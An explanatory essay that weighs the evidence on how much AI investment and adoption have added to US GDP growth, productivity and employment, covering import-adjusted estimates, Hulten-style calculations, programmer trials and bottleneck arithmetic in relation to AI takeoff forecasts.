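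Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year from now on, GDP would stay higher, but their spending would add nothing to its growth after 2026. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate, so one that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 28% a year adds about 1.1 percentage points.

### Furman's 92% and Goldman's "basically zero"

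In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote on X that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year. He calculated that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% without those categories (Lichtenberg, 2025). A few months later Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 (Gizmodo, 2026).

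Furman and Hatzius differ mainly in how they treat imports. Furman counted what companies bought, wherever it came from. Futurism (2026) quotes Hatzius as saying the effect was much smaller than people thought because most AI equipment is imported. Goldman had similarly estimated in 2025 that AI had added only $45 billion to measured US GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. But its analysts thought official statistics missed most of AI's contribution, which they put at $160 billion, or 0.3 points a year, according to Fortune (2025). To get that figure, they took technology companies' revenue and subtracted price rises, imported inputs and foreign sales of goods made abroad.

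Furman's 92% is also a share of a very low growth rate. His figures imply that the economy was growing at about 1.2% a year and that technology investment supplied about 1.1 points of it. Statisticians have since revised growth to 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second, according to Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026). If technology still contributed 1.1 points, its share of the new average of about 2% would be a little over half. This is approximate because Furman's numbers are rounded and the revisions may have changed technology investment too.

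His category was also broader than AI, since it includes medical instruments, photocopiers and ordinary office computers, as Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, notes in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, tried to count only AI-related spending over the same six months and found a contribution of half a percentage point, according to Fortune (2025).

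Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. That would have helped other industries and might have replaced about half of what AI added, so he didn't claim that the economy would have stalled.

Furman's and Hatzius's claims are compatible, because Furman was describing where the growth in spending came from and Hatzius was describing how much of that spending produced output in the United States. Hatzius's number is better for judging whether AI had a large effect on the US economy in 2025, though "zero" is more precise than the data allow.

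### Estimates since then

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, has no separate line for AI, so there is no official figure for AI's contribution. Soto and colleagues came closest to one, though their views are their own and not the Federal Reserve's. They added up growth in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, they scaled down the trade figures using the share of capital goods in trade.

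AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of that quarter's growth.

TD Securities, an investment bank, estimated that AI lowered growth by almost 0.6 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, as FXStreet (2026) reported. It found about the same boost from investment as the Federal Reserve economists, so they disagree almost entirely about imports. TD counted imports of semiconductors as well as computers. Some of those chips may have gone into inventories, which would explain how imports could exceed investment.

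| Period | Who made the estimate | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | about 1.1 points | |
| All of 2025 | Hatzius | | about zero |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Federal Reserve economists | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Last quarter of 2025 | TD Securities | about 0.7 points | about −0.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Federal Reserve economists | about 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
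| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Menzie Chinn | | about zero |

The economist Menzie Chinn found that, in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software and imports of computers and semiconductors made contributions to GDP that roughly cancelled out (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026). He had found the same for earlier quarters, except the second quarter of 2026 (*“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Econbrowser, 2026).

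Knightley's estimate is higher partly because he subtracted only net imports. The United States imports about $60 billion of computers, chips and related goods a month but also exports $17 billion. He also corrected imports for the sharp rise in chip prices, so that paying more for the same chips didn't count as importing more. He suspected his measure was slightly too high and settled on about a third of US growth.

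The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This was higher than BEA's first estimate of 3.4%, but Chinn's comparison suggests that little of the 4.3% came directly from AI equipment.

Takeoff is about world output, which includes the servers that the United States imports. The four companies are spending about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, which is 0.25% of world output and about a twelfth of the roughly $4 trillion that ordinary growth will add in a year. The effect on output is smaller than that, because some of the extra spending only pays for higher prices and some of the workers and factories would otherwise have produced something else. Including other companies' spending would raise the fraction. An effect of this size is large for one industry, but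 far less than the $12 trillion a year that world output would have to add to double in eight years.

### Rising prices for chips, power and labour

In 2021 Christiano expected chip manufacturing to expand so quickly in the years before AI automates its own development that it would bid up the prices of its inputs. Some of this has begun. US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026).

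Memory is one of the inputs in shortest supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Soto and colleagues call its supply a binding constraint as models get larger. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the most common type of computer memory, and most of the high-bandwidth kind, so a shortage at these companies can raise costs for the whole industry. The price of a given amount of computing has still fallen with each new generation of AI chips, so AI doesn't necessarily become more expensive when the equipment does.

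Electricity has become more expensive as well. PJM, which runs the power grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price for most of its region rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after that. Data centres were a major cause, though plant closures and changes to PJM's rules also contributed. Companies that want to build their own gas plants face a queue for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, said in late 2025 that it had sold nearly all it could build through 2028.

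The boom is also competing with other construction. Baker cites widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes to competition from data centres. Knightley instead blames high mortgage rates and house prices. Both could be right, since borrowing for AI may have helped raise interest rates, although Baker doubts that it explains most of the rise.

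If equipment prices rose by 13% over the whole year, the four companies' 78% increase in spending would buy only about 57% more equipment. Dollar figures would then overstate how quickly computing power is growing, which matters for the forecasts. Rising prices are consistent with Yudkowsky's argument that speeding up one stage of production leaves the others as bottlenecks. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

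### Spending as a bet on future revenue

A sceptic could object that capital spending is only a cost, and shows what companies hope AI will do. Kalyani and Li (2026) found in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* that the largest firms that were optimistic about AI accounted for all the growth in capital spending and research budgets among US public companies in 2025. They measured optimism from what executives said on quarterly earnings calls. If a small number of managers are wrong about AI in the same way, the whole boom could be a mistake.

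We can estimate how much this spending has to earn. Alphabet expects servers to last six years and data centres between seven and 40. Assuming all four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does and their buildings last 20 years on average, they would need to recover about $90 billion a year for six years to pay for what they bought in 2026. Including purchases from 2024 and 2025 raises this to about $175 billion a year, before electricity, staff or any profit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers pay about $140 billion a year in total, and only part of that goes to computing.

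The four companies can also use the equipment to sell advertising and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion. But they now spend nearly all the cash their businesses produce on property and equipment. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same period of 2025, they spent $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. Both spending figures exclude finance leases, a form of long-term rental that Fitzgerald's totals include.

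The largest cloud companies will probably depend more on lenders in 2027. Bank of America estimates that they could spend up to $1.163 trillion that year, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The four companies and Oracle had already issued $218 billion of bonds by September 2026.

Gradualists reply that Christiano predicted trillions of dollars a year of investment, made mostly in the hope of future profit, while Yudkowsky at first all but ruled out spending on that scale. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, four or five companies will together spend more than $1 trillion in a year before the most powerful AI arrives. That would count against Yudkowsky's initial view of the economics whether or not the investors get their money back.

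The spending is still smaller than what Christiano described, which included hundreds of billions of dollars at Google alone for automating AI research. Alphabet's capital spending is about $200 billion, but this also pays for search, video and cloud customers. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing about 1.7-fold a year, it would pass 10% of US GDP by about 2030. That is the low end of Christiano's range for Google and its peers. The four companies can't finance that much spending from their current earnings.

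Christiano's argument also requires the investments to pay off, since the earnings from each system justify a larger investment in the next. If the data centres of 2026 don't earn back their cost, lenders will be less willing to fund larger ones, and investment will stop growing. The telecoms companies of 2000 also spent enormous amounts because they expected demand, and many went bankrupt when it came too late for them to pay their debts. Their spending was a real economic event, and others used their cables for years, but it didn't lead to ever larger investments.

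## How much has AI changed GDP, productivity and employment so far?

Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses them afterwards. The gains from using AI are harder to find. Estimates for the United States range from nothing measurable to about 1.3% of output. The highest covers the period from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the summer of 2025, and is still less than the economy usually grows in a year.

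### Hulten's theorem

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on output start from a result Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an economy uses its resources efficiently and a technology slightly lowers the cost of some activity, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly that activity's share of the economy times the percentage saving.

For example, suppose an economy produces $100 of output a year, of which $4.60 pays for work that AI can usefully do. If AI makes that work 14.4% cheaper, it costs $3.94, and the 66 cents' worth of labour and equipment saved can produce something else, which raises TFP by 0.66%.

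Those are the inputs that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used to estimate AI's effect over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, built up the two numbers from studies of individual tasks. *AI Economics* (2026), an explainer, writes the calculation as a product of four terms:

- About 20% of work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could speed up considerably. Economists call these tasks exposed.
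- In about 23% of exposed tasks, using AI would be cheaper than paying a person within ten years.
- Labour makes up about 53% of the cost of these tasks.
- AI saves about 27% of the labour in each task.

The first two terms multiply to 4.6% and the last two to 14.4%. The 27% is the midpoint of the results from two experiments, in which AI raised the output of customer-support staff by 14% and cut the time for professional writing by 40%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs a system built for each workplace.

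Acemoglu's first draft, in April 2024, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71%. The economist Tyler Cowen warned in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that this was the gain for the whole decade, or 0.07% a year. Cowen thought 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Acemoglu instead lowered his estimate to less than 0.55%, because the early experiments tested easy tasks. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. He expected GDP to rise more than TFP, by roughly 1% over the decade, because companies would also invest more.

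### How the answer changes with the inputs

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so anyone who disputes one can replace it. The table raises Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and keeps labour's share at 53%.

| Exposed tasks | Exposed tasks where AI is cheaper | Labour saved per task | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% | 0.16% |
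| 50% | 50% | 27% | 3.6% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 10.7% | 1.0% |

The case for raising exposure to 50% is fairly good. Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 study Acemoglu used, estimated that language models alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, or 47–56% with software built around them. Much of that software now exists. The 50% in the second column is still a guess, because no study comparable to the computer-vision one covers the language models of 2026.

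Anthropic researchers estimated in November 2025, based on 100,000 conversations, that Claude had cut the time people needed for their tasks by about 80%. This is probably too high for ordinary work, because Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without it, and people tend to bring it the tasks it does well. The researchers also left out the time people spent checking the work after the conversation. Using a version of Hulten's theorem, they calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. In January 2026, Anthropic lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for the tasks Claude failed at.

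The result of Acemoglu's formula depends heavily on its inputs. In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published values in it and got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, close to Cowen's preferred rate.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the formula itself because it counts only savings on existing tasks, which leaves out new drugs and better chip designs. The critique argues that even a mild change, such as more fields of research relying on heavy computing, could double productivity growth. This objection matters a lot for forecasts, because Christiano's argument for rapid growth depends on AI speeding up research and manufacturing, and Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, can't rule that out. It matters less for estimates of AI's effect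 so far, since discoveries take years to reach production.

### Estimates of the gains so far

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They ask people who used it in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In November 2024, users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Most workers hadn't used it, so the average saving across all workers was 1.4%. Using a standard model of production, the economists estimate that this saving raised productivity by 1.1%.

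When they repeated the survey in August 2025, the time saved had risen to 1.6% of all work hours. This implied that generative AI had raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared. If that is right, AI raised productivity more in under three years than Acemoglu expected in ten. The economist Tom Cunningham's estimate for 2024, about 0.5% of output, is less than half of theirs for that year.

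The survey's 1.3% gain was worth about $400 billion a year in the United States in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue that summer was about $17 billion, and many of their customers lived in other countries. Other companies also sold AI, and users often gain much more than they pay, as the accounting firm did when it saved $300 in wages for $100. Still, the gain was more than twenty times the two main sellers' revenue, which suggests that workers overestimate the time they save or that much of this time doesn't go into producing more.

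Managers report much less. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. An executive could easily miss a gain of 1%, particularly if it consists of a few spare minutes per person per day. But those minutes add to GDP only if they lead to more output, and executives are better placed than individual workers to notice extra output.

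### Official productivity figures

Labour productivity (output per hour) in American businesses grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The headline measure, which excludes farms, grew by 2.1% in 2025.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2024 (including farms) | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
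| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Average, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Average, late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.1% |

The latest release put US productivity growth at 3.6% for the third quarter. Economists had expected 2.8%, but the quarterly figures are volatile (Mutikani, 2026, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 1.4% growth for the second quarter, then raised it to 2.1%. Growth over a full year is more reliable, and it exactly matched the average since 1947 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

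Productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s, but that growth is not unusually fast by the standards of the past eighty years. It also grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate quadrupled during 2025 and quadrupled again by September 2026.

### Why the rise is hard to attribute to AI

The timing of the productivity acceleration doesn't fit AI very well. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates it to the beginning of 2023 and calculates growth of 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT was only about a month old at the start of that period. The whole industry of general AI systems earned about $1 billion in 2023, so AI can't have caused much of that year's improvement. AI could have replaced the original cause later, but aggregate productivity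 figures can't show when one cause replaced another.

Some of the increase came from revisions. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Average productivity growth since late 2019 went from 2.0% to 2.2% (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The new count of hours is presumably better, but a revision to the job count changed the average by 0.2 percentage points, which is a large part of any effect AI could plausibly have had.

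Productivity forecasts made from incomplete data can be wrong. In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the gains from AI were becoming visible. He based the figure on a downward revision to employment and early estimates of strong output growth at the end of the year. Output grew less than estimated, and the official productivity figure for 2025 is now 2.1%.

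Changes in who works can also raise output per hour without making anyone more productive. Suppose 90 workers each produce $80 an hour and 10 produce $30, for an average of $75. If five of the lower-paid workers leave, the average rises to about $77.40, or 3.2% more, although each remaining worker produces as much as before. Tighter immigration policy could have had this effect, since many recent immigrants work in low-wage jobs.

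ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reports economists' view that AI investment was raising output in 2025 while companies hired slowly. It also lists trade and immigration policy, and firms' uncertainty about how many staff they need, as reasons for the weak hiring. A company that is unsure whether AI will soon do a job may leave it vacant and ask its existing staff to work harder. Output per hour then rises because of managers' expectations about AI, even if the company doesn't use it.

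Tariffs probably affected how productivity growth varied during 2025. Output per hour in the business sector fell at a 1.0% annual rate in the first quarter, then rose at 4.5% and 5.2% annual rates in the next two. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* (2026) describes the third quarter as a rebound from a weak first half and raises tariff policy as a factor. Measuring growth from the first quarter's low point would overstate the trend.

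Labour productivity also rises when companies give each worker more equipment. The AI boom has been partly an investment boom, so some of the productivity rise could come from data centres whose output customers barely use yet. BLS's notes list technology, investment, use of capacity, management skill and workforce effort as influences on productivity, but don't separate their effects.

Labour's share of business output is an ambiguous clue to AI's effect. It should fall when AI replaces paid work and turns wages into profits, as happened at the accounting firm, but it also falls when companies raise prices faster than pay. The share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, the prices of what businesses produced rose at an annual rate of 7.0%,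 while hourly pay rose at 2.7%. Prices alone can account for most of that quarter's fall, and the share was already in a long decline before ChatGPT.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

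A company in trouble might cut its exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm in the same month. This removed the effect of anything that affected all of a firm's young workers equally. They also found that employment fell mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them, not where they used it to learn or improve their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff.

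In their August 2026 update, the gap had widened to 19%. The update's title begins with "No Widespread Displacement", probably because the gap is small relative to national employment. People aged 22 to 25 are roughly 7% of American workers. If two-fifths of them would normally hold the most exposed jobs, a 19% gap amounts to about half a percent of national employment, and some of the people affected will have found other work. Because the gap compares two groups, it can also widen when less exposed jobs grow, even if nobody loses an exposed job.

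One rival explanation is remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on computers, so people can also do them from home, where beginners are harder to train. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their whole team received about a fifth more feedback on their code than those with distant teammates, an advantage that mostly disappeared when the offices closed for Covid. A company that went remote therefore has less reason to hire beginners and more reason to hire experienced workers, which would produce the same pattern by age and occupation.

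The Stanford study tested whether remote work explains the gap by leaving out occupations that people can easily do from home. Young workers still lost ground in the remaining jobs exposed to AI, so remote work is unlikely to be the full explanation. It could still account for part of the gap, because dropping those occupations also removes many of the jobs in which people use AI most.

Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and advertisements for software jobs started to fall that spring, months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily in 2021 and could more easily stop hiring beginners than dismiss experienced staff. But this explanation becomes weaker each year that the gap keeps widening, because interest rates have fallen from their peak and the 2021 hiring boom is now five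 years old.

### Studies that find little or no effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and teaching, and linked their answers to government records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their pay and hours hardly differed from those of similar workers who didn't use them. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of more than a percent or two. Employment also didn't change noticeably at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

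The Danish and American results may both be right. The Danish data end in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents. They also mainly concern people who already had jobs, while the Stanford gap appears among people companies might have hired but didn't. Denmark also has strong unions and didn't have the American hiring boom of 2021.

In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since ChatGPT with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet entered offices. The mix was changing only slightly faster than during the internet's early years, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. This method would detect large movements of workers between occupations, but it would probably miss a fall in junior hiring within them, because a company that replaces two beginners with one experienced programmer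 barely changes the mix.

Current national figures don't suggest mass layoffs. US employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, and had 7.5 million job openings. Hours worked were almost flat in the third quarter while output grew at 3.7%, so companies are producing more without hiring much. AI could be the reason, but so could anything else that raises productivity.

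### Distance from 9% and 19% growth

In Christiano's test, world output must grow by about 9% a year to double in eight years, and by 19% a year to double in four. A generous estimate would credit AI with the whole 0.7-point improvement in US productivity growth compared with the 2010s, including the part that came before ChatGPT. Because the BLS figures cover about three-quarters of the economy, AI would then be adding roughly 0.5 points a year to US GDP growth, or about $170 billion a year.

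World growth is 3.1%, which is 5.9 points short of the 9% needed to double output in eight years. If every country gained as much from AI as this generous estimate implies for the United States, AI would supply about a twelfth of those 5.9 points, and about a thirtieth of the acceleration needed to double output in four years. In the highest row of the Hulten table, which assumes that AI saves 80% of the labour in a quarter of all work, AI would supply about a sixth of the 5.9 points.

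Investment data can support much higher forecasts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI would have to be to justify technology companies' spending. In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to how productive it expects the equipment to be. The spending they project for 2027 is worthwhile only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. Such a rise would add 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030 and take AI to about 8% of the economy.

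The economists' other scenarios assume up to two more leaps of the same size, each with a 50% chance, and add as much as 58 points by 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. If the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year from 2026, total growth would average about 3% a year in the first scenario and 13–14% in the most extreme. Only the most extreme scenario exceeds 9%, and it stays below 19%. The method also assumes that the companies are right about future profits, so it can't be used to check whether their optimism is justified.

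AI's effect on growth could become large soon even if it is small today. If AI adds 0.5 percentage points to growth and its contribution doubled every year, it would pass the 5.9 points needed for 9% growth in about three and a half years. AI revenue has been growing faster than that. But official productivity growth was higher in 2024 than in 2025 or the year to September 2026, while AI companies' sales grew more than tenfold.

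## Why do large gains on single tasks shrink in the totals?

American output per hour is growing at its average rate since 1947, although studies of individual tasks often find that AI makes people much faster. Software is the best place to study this gap, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every stage of the work.

### What the studies of programmers found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks from their real work, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their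 time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The sample was small, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. The projects were also hard for the AI of early 2025 to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them well. Earlier experiments on short, self-contained tasks had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster.

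METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Such trials need people willing to work without AI, so they become less reliable as AI improves.

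Company records avoid this problem but lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval before it is added to the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

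AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month whose use hadn't changed, their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then grew with use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so the researchers consider their results an upper bound for the industry. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, which raised the tool cost of each pull request more than tenfold.

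In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Agents that work under a developer's supervision brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or published versions of the software, by 30%.

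Some of these gains may occur because people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far less than the increase from AI agents but not much less than the 30% increase in releases.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even wider gap. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised developers' output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%.

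### Bottlenecks

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, and 30 of them go into writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes 3 hours and the whole project takes 73, so a team can finish 100/73, or 1.37, times as many projects. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The 30% in the example is realistic, since the blogger Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25–35% of the work of producing software.

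| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Once AI does 30% of the work ten times as fast, making it even faster adds little to overall speed. Extending it to more of the work adds much more, and the largest gains come from the last few percent. This arithmetic underlies Yudkowsky's argument that speeding up one stage of production leaves the others as bottlenecks.

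The GitHub study applies a similar idea to a chain of stages, from lines of code to files to commits and so on up to releases. At each stage, people combine the material from the stage below with their own effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra material can make up for missing effort. At zero, extra material is useless without extra effort, while at 0.5 the model gives the same formula as Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law implies. With their settings, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%.

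The table compares the measured gains from autocomplete with the gains the model implies, given the increase in lines of code. The last column gives the measured gains from supervised agents.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
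| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The economists chose the model's two settings to fit the autocomplete figures, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. With the same settings, the model underestimates the gains in files, commits and pull requests from supervised agents. That makes sense if agents also help with the later stages, while autocomplete only helps people type. The bottleneck therefore moves towards the finished product as the tools improve.

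Amdahl's law also applies to the whole economy. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, who earn roughly $250 billion a year, or 0.8% of US output. If AI made all of them 2.8 times as productive, as the 180% increase in commits might suggest, output would rise by about 0.5%. If the 30% increase in releases is the better measure, output would rise by about 0.2%.

### Checking the work

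Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, a worker spends 5 minutes describing the job and 15 minutes checking the result, and in half of cases she still has to do the job by hand. The job then takes 50 minutes on average, a saving of 17%. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 65 minutes and AI slows her down. In METR's first trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

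Checking can also become a bottleneck for a whole company. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to approval.

The company kept up mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality doesn't seem to have fallen suddenly. But that measure doesn't count faults that customers find months later, and the time spent fixing those would reduce the gain.

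### Time that workers keep for themselves

A worker who finishes early can do more work or take it easier. If AI saves her two hours a week and she spends one of them reading the news, her employer gets half the gain, and official statistics still count both hours as work. GDP doesn't include the value of her easier week.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In screen recordings from METR's first trial, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may explain why many kept using it after it had slowed them down. In the second trial, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

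Developers at the company with the doubling target worked slightly more. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The public target probably discouraged them from slowing down. Most workers don't have a target like that, and the Danish chatbot users who reported saving 3% of their time worked about the same hours for the same pay as everyone else.

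Some of the saved time also goes into work that isn't worth much. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even these answers may be too high, since the developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about that result.

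### Competing for the same customers

A company can gain from AI at its competitors' expense, just as an ad can move a customer from one shoe shop to another without raising the shops' combined sales. Each firm's staff could correctly report that AI had made them more productive, but the economy's total gain would be smaller than the sum of the firms' gains.

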